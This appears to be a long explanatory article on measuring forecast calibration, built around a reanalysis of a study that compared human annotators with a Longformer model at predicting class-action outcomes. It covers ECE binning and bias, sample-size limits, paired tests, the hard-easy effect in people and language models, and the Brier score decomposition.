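| Stretch the ratings from 50 to 100% | 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5, 100% | 16.0 points | 24.3 points |
| Midpoints of five equal bins from 50 to 100% | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95% | 17.1 points | 23.8 points |

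The results range from 3.5 to almost 27 points, even though the annotators' predictions don't change. Any of these rules could produce an ECE of 17.5 points with some mix of ratings, so we can't tell from that figure alone which rule Semo and colleagues used.

Two rules can also give the same ECE while implying opposite errors at low ratings. If the annotators used each rating equally often, dividing the ratings by five and mapping them onto a range from 50 to 100% both give an ECE of about 16 points. Under the first rule, the annotators were underconfident by about 12 points when they gave low ratings and overconfident by 30 when they gave high ones. Under the second, they were overconfident by about 11 points at low ratings and 34 at high ones. Whether they should trust their hesitant predictions more or less therefore depends on the rule.

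The last two rules fit the two-way choice best because they never give an answer a probability below 50%. Under either rule, the annotators' ECE must be at least 6 points however they spread their ratings, which is slightly worse than the Longformer's reported 5.14 points. Their ECE could be close to 6 points only if almost all of their low ratings were 1s. The students in Tekin and Roediger's experiment rarely used the lower part of their scales, and if the annotators were similar, their ECE was probably well above 6 points. The ratings therefore support the claim that the annotators were less well calibrated than the model, provided that "very sure" meant close to certain. They don't establish how large the gap was, so they don't support the paper's ratio of more than three to one.

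### What any order-preserving rule leaves unchanged

All five rules give higher probabilities to higher ratings, so the choice of rule can change the ECE but not which predictions the annotators were surer about. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, is therefore the same under all five rules.

Temperature scaling is a rule of this kind. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) also used such rules, fitting a curve for each of 22 combinations of model and task to convert small language models' stated confidence into probabilities. All 22 curves rose steadily, so a user who kept only the answers above some cut-off would have kept the same ones after the conversion, provided the cut-off was converted too.

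The annotators' ratings discriminated poorly between right and wrong predictions. Accuracy differed by only 8.4 points between the two groups, which is about one standard error, or roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce. If we pick one right and one wrong prediction at random, the right one is in the higher-rated group 53% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random ratings.

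The paper's appendix also makes it possible to separate predicted wins from predicted losses:

| Prediction | Rating | Complaints | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1 to 3 | 82 | 47 | 57% |
| Win | 4 or 5 | 33 | 18 | 55% |
| Loss | 1 to 3 | 73 | 33 | 45% |
| Loss | 4 or 5 | 12 | 9 | 75% |

The annotators' confident predictions of a win came true slightly less often than their less confident ones. They were more accurate overall when confident only because of 12 predictions of a loss. They may have been able to recognise some hopeless complaints, but 12 predictions are too few to establish this.

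The five separate ratings could contain more information than the two groups. In Tekin and Roediger's experiment, accuracy rose most between ratings of 4 and 5, from 64% to 88%. Semo and colleagues combined those two ratings in their appendix, so it wouldn't show a similar rise among the annotators.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are quick to give, familiar to most people, and close to how lawyers talk. A lawyer will readily call a case strong or weak but may hesitate to give it a 72% chance of winning, and might make up a number if pressed.

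Research on response scales suggests that people lose little by using ratings. Tekin and Roediger gave other groups of students scales with 4, 20 or 100 points and found that confidence was related to accuracy in much the same way on every scale. A 5 on the five-point scale was about as reliable as a rating between 81 and 100 on the 100-point scale. The results were similar when students had to recognise faces. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents used a verbal scale, a numerical scale or a combination of the two, and the type of scale made no significant difference to their probabilities for any of the 12 simple cases.

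Very fine scales may also offer precision that people don't use. Tekin and Roediger describe an earlier memory experiment in which people with a 99-point scale often chose multiples of five, which made it in effect a 20-point scale. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, which discusses how doctors assess their own knowledge, questions whether they can meaningfully distinguish "very confident" from "extremely confident" and warns that too many categories could make ratings less accurate.

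These findings support using ratings to measure which answers people are surer about, but they don't show what probability a rating represents. Even the 100-point scale in the memory experiments ran from "not confident at all" to "totally confident", so a student who typed 30 wasn't claiming a 30% chance of being right. The accuracy at a given rating also varies from task to task. Accuracy was 88% at a rating of 5 for old words, but 60% at the annotators' ratings of 4 and 5 combined for class actions, so researchers can't use one task's conversion table for another. The same problem arises when they ask language models for a rating from 1 to 10.

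### Other ways to ask

The most direct alternative is to ask for a probability, as researchers have done with lawyers forecasting their own cases. On a full-range scale, the annotator would give the plaintiff's chance of winning, from 0 to 100%. This gives both the prediction and the confidence, since 20% means a predicted loss with 80% confidence. The disadvantage is that the annotator has to make both judgments at once. Tekin and Roediger describe an experiment by Benjamin, Tullis and Lee in which people gave their decision and their certainty in a single response. Those with more response options appeared to recognise fewer words correctly, though other researchers dispute that result.

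On a half-range scale, the annotator would first choose win or loss and then give a confidence between 50% and 100%. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* describes this as the typical method in studies with general knowledge questions, where 50% means a guess and 100% means certainty. The scale makes clear what "very unsure" means, and when there are only two outcomes, researchers can convert the answers to full-range probabilities without losing information. But the scale doesn't work if settlement is a third outcome, because confidence can then fall below 50%.

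The starting point of a scale may have little effect on how people use it. Tekin and Roediger also describe a study in which Dodson and Dobolyi compared nine confidence scales for witnesses picking someone from a police lineup. Some scales were verbal, and the numerical ones started at either 0 or 50. The relation between confidence and accuracy was generally the same on all nine.

Researchers could also let lawyers use their own words and account for the vagueness. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase by a spread of probabilities rather than one fixed number, because a person who says "high confidence" may mean anything from 80 to 100%, and someone else may mean something different. If "likely" is spread evenly from 60 to 80%, half of each "likely" prediction counts towards the 60 to 70% bin and half towards the 70 to 80% bin. The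 ECE can then be calculated much as before.

Recalibration also works differently with this method. There is no number to adjust, so Wang and colleagues calculate how often a speaker should replace one phrase with another. An overconfident speaker might need to say "maybe" in 30% of the cases where they now say "likely". The drawback is that researchers first have to find out what people mean by each phrase. Wang and colleagues used a survey of radiologists for this, and a study of lawyers would need its own survey.

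Finally, researchers could fit the conversion to known outcomes. For the annotators, ratings 1 to 3 would become 51.6% and ratings 4 and 5 would become 60%. This would make the two-group ECE zero, but only on the 200 complaints used to fit the conversion. Anyone who wants to rely on the ratings could test the conversion on new complaints to see whether the ratings have a stable meaning. That test wouldn't show whether the annotators were well calibrated, because the researchers would have supplied the probabilities.

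A simpler solution would be to keep the five ratings and print a probability beside each, from "very unsure (about 50%)" to "very sure (about 95%)". This might have few drawbacks. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* describes a memory experiment where adding numbers to a verbal scale made no difference to accuracy at each level of confidence. The annotators could have worked just as quickly, and Semo and colleagues could have calculated the ECE from probabilities the annotators had seen and accepted.

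## What two hundred cases can show

Semo and colleagues' figures for the annotators come from only 200 complaints, so even if they converted the ratings sensibly, another 200 would have given somewhat different figures. Chance can raise or lower a measured accuracy, but it tends to raise an ECE.

### How precise the accuracy figures are

The standard error, or typical chance error, of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For the annotators' 53.5%, it is 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, and intervals built this way should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

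| | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, all complaints | 107 of 200 | 53.5% | 47 to 60% |
| Longformer, all complaints | 126 of 200 | 63% | 56 to 70% |
| Annotators, complaints they rated 4 or 5 | 27 of 45 | 60% | 46 to 74% |
| Longformer, the same 45 | 30 of 45 | 67% | 53 to 80% |

Both of the annotators' intervals include 50%, so these results don't rule out guessing, even on the complaints they felt sure about. The Longformer's interval for all 200 complaints lies above 50%.

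This textbook formula makes intervals slightly too narrow in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. For the 45 confident predictions, the Wilson interval runs from 45% to 73%, and for all 200 it is almost the same as the interval in the table.

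### Comparing two forecasters on the same cases

The model's accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher than the annotators'. If the two results came from separate sets of complaints, the difference would have a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to 19 points. A Bayesian calculation of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, gives a probability of about 97% that the model is truly more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that the model has an advantage, but the size of that advantage is still quite uncertain.

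The two results come from the same complaints, so a paired test is appropriate. The exact McNemar test leaves out the complaints that both forecasters got right or both got wrong, because these can't show which forecaster is better. It then checks whether the remaining complaints divide more unevenly than coin tosses would. *CHAIN*, a 2026 paper on forecasting with language models, uses this test to compare the accuracy of forecasting methods on identical questions.

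The model was right about 19 more complaints than the annotators, but the totals don't show how often the two disagreed. These are three of the possibilities:

| Both right | Only the model right | Only the annotators right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 46 | 27 | 0.04 |
| 67 | 59 | 40 | 0.07 |
| 55 | 71 | 52 | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a division at least this uneven if the two were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The middle row shows roughly what would happen if the model's mistakes were unrelated to the annotators'. If both tended to fail on the same hard complaints, as in the first row, the 9.5-point difference would be significant.

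To run the test, researchers need to know whether each forecaster was right about each complaint. Semo and colleagues released their code, the annotators' answers and a sample of 3,000 cases, but they don't mention releasing the Longformer's individual predictions. Someone could train a new model on the sample, but it would learn from fewer than half as many cases as the original did.

### Why chance alone produces calibration error

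Suppose a forecaster gives 60% confidence to 40 predictions, and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average 24 will be right, but one sample may have 21 right and another 27. The accuracies in those two samples, 52.5% and 67.5%, average to 60%, but the ECE is 7.5 points in both because it ignores the direction of the error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) use this argument in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* to explain why ECE overestimates the error of a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated in every bin.

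The size of this effect follows from the standard error. In a bin of n predictions, the share right varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). If that variation roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, its average distance from p, ignoring direction, is √(2 ÷ π) standard errors, or about 0.8. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster:

expected gap in a bin ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

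If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 predictions, spread evenly over five bins, each bin holds 40. With p near 0.6 in each bin, the expected gap per bin is 0.8 × √(0.24 ÷ 40), or about 6 percentage points. The ECE is the average of the five gaps, so the expected ECE is also about 6 points.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) demonstrates the effect with a model fitted to predict deaths within 30 days, using data from 40,830 heart attack patients. It measures the model's calibration with a relative of the ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. On samples of 500 patients, the average error was 1.3 percentage points, barely above the 1.2 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. On 32,000 patients, the same model's error was 0.44 points. Someone with only the small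 sample would therefore have thought the model's calibration error was about three times as large as it was.

The bias shrinks when the true error is large, because chance then rarely moves a bin's accuracy to the other side of the diagonal. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a formula for this case too. Applied to five bins of 40 predictions, it gives these averages:

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE |
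|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5 points | 7.4 points |
| 10 points | 10.7 points |
| 15 points | 15.2 points |

### The annotators' 17.5 points and the model's 5.14

The annotators' ECE of 17.5 points is far more than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance. With five evenly filled bins, such a forecaster would exceed 10 points in only about one sample in twenty. Uneven bins would lower the error expected from chance, so we don't need to know how often the annotators used each rating. The standard error of their ECE is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10.5 to 24.5 points.

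This calculation takes the conversion from ratings to probabilities as given, although that conversion is unknown. If low ratings meant 50% and high ratings meant 75%, the annotators' two-group ECE would be 4.6 points, and a calibrated forecaster would get about 3.8 points by chance alone. The annotators would then show no clear sign of miscalibration.

The Longformer's ECE was 5.14 points before temperature scaling and 2.34 points after. With 200 complaints in five evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would score below 5.14 about one time in three, so the first figure is compatible with either perfect calibration or a moderate error. The same model would score below 2.34 less than one time in fifty, so the second figure is surprisingly low. It would be less surprising if most of the predictions fell into one or two bins, or if Semo and colleagues fitted the temperature to the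 same complaints or calculated the ECE on a larger set.

If both ECEs come from the 200 annotated complaints and the two forecasters' errors are unrelated, the difference of 12.4 points is about three standard errors. The upward bias can't explain the difference, because it inflates a small ECE more than a large one and so narrows the gap between them. The difference is therefore probably real if the conversion was reasonable, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 21 points.

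Training the same model again would also change its ECE. The paper's appendix reports BERT's ECE after temperature scaling as 5.06 points, with a standard deviation of 1.96. It gives no standard deviation for the Longformer, so the drop from 5.14 to 2.34 could differ in another training run.

### How the number of bins changes the result

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly filled bins, the expected ECE grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The next table uses a p of 0.6 and compares the 200 annotated complaints with the 1,851 that Semo and colleagues used for validation.

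| Bins | Chance ECE, 200 cases | Chance ECE, 1,851 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 8.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 12.4 points | 4.1 points |

If the Longformer's ECEs came from the validation set, 5.14 points with five bins would be a real but modest error, and 2.34 points would be close to perfect calibration.

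Using very few bins can hide real errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, enough to keep chance error small. With 15 bins they measured a calibration error of about 2 points, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice that. A researcher with only 200 cases can't safely use finer bins, because with so few cases in each bin, chance alone can look like calibration error.

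The same problem arises when researchers divide cases into groups, for example by area of law. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the upward bias increases as the groups get smaller, and that reporting only the worst group increases it further. A lawyer could appear badly calibrated on wage claims just because the sample included few of them.

### Testing and correcting an ECE

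*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes one remedy, consistency sampling, which estimates the scores a calibrated forecaster would get by chance. In the simplest version, a researcher keeps the forecaster's stated probabilities but simulates the outcomes, so that a prediction made with 70% confidence has a 70% chance of coming true. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of ECEs to compare with the forecaster's actual ECE. The method doesn't assume evenly filled bins or a normal distribution.

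Researchers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around an ECE. They draw 200 cases at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculate the ECE, and do this many times. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the usual version gives misleading intervals for calibration error. Each new sample adds upward bias, and the interval can never include zero, even for a perfect forecaster. They suggest correcting the bias in each new sample, but they haven't yet tested how reliable the resulting intervals are.

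The bootstrap can also compare two forecasters. The researcher keeps both forecasts for each complaint drawn, then calculates the difference between the two forecasters' ECEs. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) did this for two ways of estimating language models' confidence. The difference in ECE was clear in 11 of 15 comparisons. The other four all used a set of only 466 questions, more than twice the number of complaints the annotators read.

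*CHAIN* uses a different paired test, which randomly swaps the two forecasters' predictions on individual questions 10,000 times to see how large a difference in ECE would arise by chance. Strictly speaking, such a test checks whether the two sets of predictions are interchangeable, so a difference in accuracy could affect the result. Tests that compare two models' calibration are still much less common than tests of a single model. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says this is because it is difficult to work out what differences would arise by chance alone.

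Another remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues do this by simulating new outcomes around the accuracy observed in each bin. Sadatsafavi and colleagues found that such corrections remove too little when a forecaster is nearly perfect, because they count some chance error as real. They prefer to shrink all the gaps by the same factor, until the smaller gaps plus chance would produce the observed average gap. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, this method cut the average false error by 52 to 66%, depending on how they drew the curve. It sometimes corrected too much when the true error was larger.

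If the cases were split evenly into five bins of 40, this method would reduce the Longformer's 5.14 points to zero, because we would expect more than that from chance alone. It would barely change the annotators' 17.5 points if their gaps were similar in every bin.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Equal-count bins reduce the bias, but researchers still have to choose how many to use. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* proposes adding bins one at a time and stopping just before accuracy fails to rise from one bin to the next. This assumes that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises, so a drop is probably noise. The annotators' ratings allow at most five bins, because there are only five possible ratings and complaints with the same rating can't sensibly be split.

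*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes a method that removes the need to choose how to group predictions. It sorts them by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group was right less often. For example, the annotators' predictions of a win came true slightly less often at the higher ratings, so the method would merge the lower-rated and higher-rated groups into one, with 65 of 115 predictions right.

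Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate the problem with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger. Changing the number of bins from 9 to 10 or 11 produced drastically different calibration plots from the same forecasts. Their plot doesn't require choosing a number of bins, and it includes a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated forecaster's results might stray by chance.

The method also measures miscalibration by how much the Brier score improves when the observed share in each merged group replaces the original probabilities. At Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day. Miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the model's score, so with recalibrated probabilities it would have beaten the constant forecast. However, this measure can't fall below zero either, and Dimitriadis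 and Puke (2026) warn in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* that merging groups this way can fit noise and introduce bias.

Dimitriadis and Puke fit a straight line between forecasts and outcomes instead, so they can test separately whether two forecasters are equally miscalibrated and whether they discriminate equally well. They compared professional forecasters of US inflation with ordinary consumers. The two groups had similar calibration, but the professionals were significantly better at telling periods of high inflation from periods of low inflation. A similar test could compare lawyers with a model if the lawyers gave probabilities.

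Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that in many practical cases, researchers can't reliably estimate the true ECE from data. They propose replacing it with a measure that checks calibration over whole ranges of probability, which researchers can test with data and which still helps people make decisions.

### How many cases would be enough?

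Suppose one forecaster is overconfident by 5 points in every bin and another by 10. With 200 cases in five equal bins, their expected ECEs are 7.4 and 10.7 points, so the bias reduces the difference from 5 points to 3.3. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points, and the worse-calibrated forecaster would have the lower ECE in roughly one sample in five.

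In larger samples the bias almost disappears. When every gap has the same sign, the ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and its standard error is about √(0.24 ÷ N) for N cases and an accuracy near 60%. The standard error of the difference between two forecasters is then √(0.48 ÷ N). To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

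N ≈ 0.48 × (2.8 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,500 cases

This is more than seven times as many complaints as the annotators read, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 250 hours. If the forecasters tended to be right about the same cases, a paired comparison would need fewer complaints. Detecting a difference as large as the reported 12.4 points would take only about 250 cases, while detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 9,000. A simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* gave similar numbers for a single model. Only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable with fewer than 500 cases, and detecting a 2-point error took more than 10,000.

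More complaints wouldn't show how much the result depends on who the annotators were. All the intervals above treat the 200 predictions as independent, but a few people made them, and a person who overrates one plaintiff's chances may overrate the next one's too. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary intervals are too narrow when test questions come in related groups, and forecasts by one person form such a group. If only two people annotated the complaints, the data can show very little about how a third would have done. A study of lawyers in general would need to divide its 1,500 forecasts among many of them and record who made each one.

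## Accuracy, difficulty and recalibration

The annotators in the class-action study were less accurate and less well calibrated than the model. Semo and colleagues suggest that the annotators' lower accuracy might explain their worse calibration. If so, the results may reflect how hard the complaints were for people more than how well people judge their own uncertainty.

### How much low accuracy could explain

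An ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence at one rating can cancel underconfidence at another in that difference but not in the ECE. The annotators were right 53.5% of the time, so if their confidence averaged 70%, their ECE was at least 16.5 points. With the same average confidence, the Longformer, which was right 63% of the time, could have had an ECE as low as 7 points.

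Suppose the annotators' confidence averaged 71% and they were overconfident at every rating, which would give exactly their reported ECE of 17.5 points. With the same confidence but 63% accuracy, their ECE could have been as low as 8 points. On these assumptions, accuracy could account for up to 9.5 points of the 12.4-point gap in ECE between the annotators and the model.

But low accuracy raises the ECE only if confidence doesn't fall with it. An annotator who is right half the time can still be well calibrated by choosing "very unsure" every time.

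### The hard-easy effect

When questions get harder, people's confidence usually falls less than their accuracy, so they tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. On general knowledge questions with two possible answers, people go from underconfident to overconfident when their accuracy drops below about 75%. Some psychologists attribute the overconfidence to biased thinking. For example, after picking an answer, people may search their memory mainly for reasons to believe it. Others argue that random error in people's judgments would produce most of the pattern without any bias.

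*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and found that the same data showed both overconfidence and underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. An invented example shows how this can happen. A lawyer forecasts 100 easy cases and gets 90% right, and forecasts 100 hard cases and gets 60% right. She gives 90% confidence when a case seems easy and 60% when it seems hard, but she misjudges the difficulty of one case in five.

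| Cases grouped by | Group | Mean confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidence | Rated 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Her confidence | Rated 60% | 60% | 66% |
| Actual difficulty | Easy | 84% | 90% |
| Actual difficulty | Hard | 66% | 60% |

The lawyer's confidence and accuracy both average 75%, so she isn't overconfident overall. But she looks overconfident in her surest predictions when they are grouped by confidence. When the same predictions are grouped by difficulty, she looks overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Both patterns arise because she misjudges which cases are hard.

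*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes two further statistical causes. The first is the limited range of the scale. If confidence runs from 50 to 100%, someone who is right half the time can't be underconfident on average, and someone who is always right can't be overconfident. Random errors near either end of the scale can also go only one way. The second is that researchers calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence. If bad luck lowers a person's accuracy on one test, it raises their overconfidence by the same amount, so the test looks both harder and more likely to make people overconfident.

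Juslin and colleagues also argue that many researchers chose misleading questions. They reviewed 95 sets of results from questions that researchers picked and 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all pairs of large German cities. People's confidence averaged 73% on both kinds of question, but they got 64% of the picked questions right and 72% of the random ones. They were therefore overconfident by 9 points on the picked questions and 1 point on the random ones.

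Critics replied that the random questions were simply easier. To test this, Juslin and colleagues compared picked and random sets on which people were about 65% accurate. Overconfidence was 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones. The choice of questions therefore mattered, but people were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions chosen at random.

Juslin and colleagues then corrected the random-question results from their own laboratory for the limits of the scale and for the subtraction problem. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by about 6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After the corrections, it fell by 2 points, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

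The review also gives a rough estimate of how overconfident to expect the annotators to be. Its trend line for random questions implies that people who are right 53.5% of the time will be overconfident by about 10 points, and people who are right 63% of the time by about 5. For picked questions, people who are right 53.5% of the time will be overconfident by about 17 points. Semo and colleagues chose their 200 complaints at random, so the line for random questions is probably the better guide. It suggests that difficulty accounts for about 5 points of the 12.4-point gap in overconfidence between the annotators and the model, compared with 9.5 if confidence didn't change with difficulty. However, forecasting lawsuits may differ from answering general knowledge questions.

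For a client, it hardly matters whether bias or noise makes a lawyer's 90% come true only 84% of the time. The cause matters more to researchers who want to compare forecasters. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proved that almost every forecaster will show the effect across a series of tests, including one who is perfectly calibrated on each question. In his model, people start with a perfectly calibrated confidence *t* and add random error when they report it. They will show the effect whenever

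variance of the error < average of t(1 − t)

In one of his examples, with *t* spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167, while estimates of the error variance from real experiments are between 0.015 and 0.03. A student who answers without reading the questions will also show the effect, so finding it in lawyers wouldn't establish that they think about uncertainty worse than a model does.

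### The same pattern in eleven language models

Language models also show the hard-easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

Whether Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident or underconfident depended on the questions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, it was right 45% of the time and 71% confident. On reading questions from a college admission test, it was right 99% of the time and 83% confident.

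Those two tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a third, LifeEval, that varies the difficulty but keeps the task the same. They gave the model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess is very unlikely to be within a year of the truth for a 25-year-old man, but very likely to be within 20 years for an 80-year-old man.

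US government life tables give the true probability that each guess falls within the range. Michael and colleagues scored the models against this probability instead of individual deaths. This avoids one of the statistical problems in the research on people, which is that luck makes some tests look harder than they are.

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. When the guess had to be within 1 year, their confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too little to difficulty. Many psychologists propose the same explanation for people.

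The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Average score | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 points | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 3.1 points | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 4.0 points | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 8.5 points | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 26.7 points | 1.00 |

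The score is the average true probability that a guess falls within the range, and the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The coefficient measures how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value near 0 means confidence follows difficulty closely, and a value near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 was about equally confident however narrow the range.

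These five models were almost equally accurate, but the worst ECE was more than ten times the best. Forecasters with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in calibration. The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The five reasoning models in the study had an average ECE of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other six models.

Some of the models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the answers for signs of this. They found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was nearly as well calibrated. The hard-easy effect remained when they used only answers without such signs.

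Any comparison with lawyers therefore depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. The class actions were hard for both lawyers and models, which favours whichever forecaster lowers its confidence most. On routine claims that lawyers predict correctly nine times in ten, the same lawyers might be underconfident, and their ECE could be much closer to a model's.

### Calibration without knowledge

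A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that this is the only perfectly calibrated forecast with no discrimination. For the whole collection of class actions, such a forecaster would give every complaint a 50.8% chance of losing.

On the 200 annotated complaints, of which plaintiffs lost 46%, this forecaster would have an ECE of 4.8 points, slightly lower than the Longformer's 5.14 before temperature scaling and less than a third of the annotators' 17.5. But it would have given every client the same prediction and been right about only 92 of the 200 complaints. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of skill when cases split almost evenly between wins and losses.

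### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score takes both calibration and discrimination into account. For each case, it squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the plaintiff won and 0 if not. It then averages the results:

Brier score = Σ (probability − outcome)² ÷ number of cases

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

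Statisticians split the score into three parts. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the split as:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, researchers group cases that received the same probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its cases that plaintiffs won. It resembles the ECE, except that squaring gives large gaps more weight. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of wins and the base rate. It is large when the forecaster separates strong cases from weak ones.

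Uncertainty depends only on the cases. It equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it is largest when wins and losses are equally common. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), it is also the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, so a forecast is useful only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration.

Suppose plaintiffs win 50 of 100 suits. A cautious lawyer gives plaintiffs a 60% chance in half of the suits and a 40% chance in the other half, and they win exactly those shares. A bold lawyer is better at separating wins from losses but is overconfident. She gives plaintiffs a 95% chance in 50 suits, of which they win 40, and a 5% chance in the other 50, of which they win 10.

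| Forecaster | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cautious lawyer | 0 points | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Bold lawyer | 15 points | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Bold lawyer, recalibrated to 80% and 20% | 0 points | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The bold lawyer has a better Brier score than the cautious lawyer, even though the cautious lawyer is perfectly calibrated and the bold one is off by 15 points. Recalibration would improve the bold lawyer's score further, but not the cautious lawyer's.

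Her exaggeration could still hurt a client, because a plaintiff who overrates the chance of winning may refuse a good settlement.

Semo and colleagues don't report Brier scores, but their published counts allow a rough estimate for the annotators. If ratings of 1 to 3 mean 50% and ratings of 4 or 5 mean 75%, the annotators score 0.253. If the two groups mean 60% and 90%, they score 0.273. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Fitting the probabilities to the outcomes afterwards improves the score only to 0.248, because the ratings separated right predictions from wrong ones poorly.

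A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is right 63% of the time, as the Longformer was, has a Brier score of 0.233 or lower. The Longformer's miscalibration would raise its score slightly. It probably scored better than the annotators here too, but both were closer to a coin toss's score than to the bold lawyer's.

Judging forecasters by calibration alone can lead researchers to choose a worse one. Resin re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that earlier researchers had rated best because it had the lowest calibration error. The method groups similar probabilities and gives each group a single corrected value, so it discards differences within the group. The version those researchers favoured also let the probabilities of the possible answers total more or less than 100%. On one set of images, it cut miscalibration by about 86% but more than doubled the Brier score, and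 accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. On a harder set, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. A smoother method that kept more of the differences between probabilities improved calibration without this loss.

### Adjusting both sides or neither

The Longformer learned from the outcomes of thousands of complaints, and Semo and colleagues then rescaled its probabilities. They don't mention showing the annotators examples with outcomes, giving them feedback on their predictions or rescaling those predictions.

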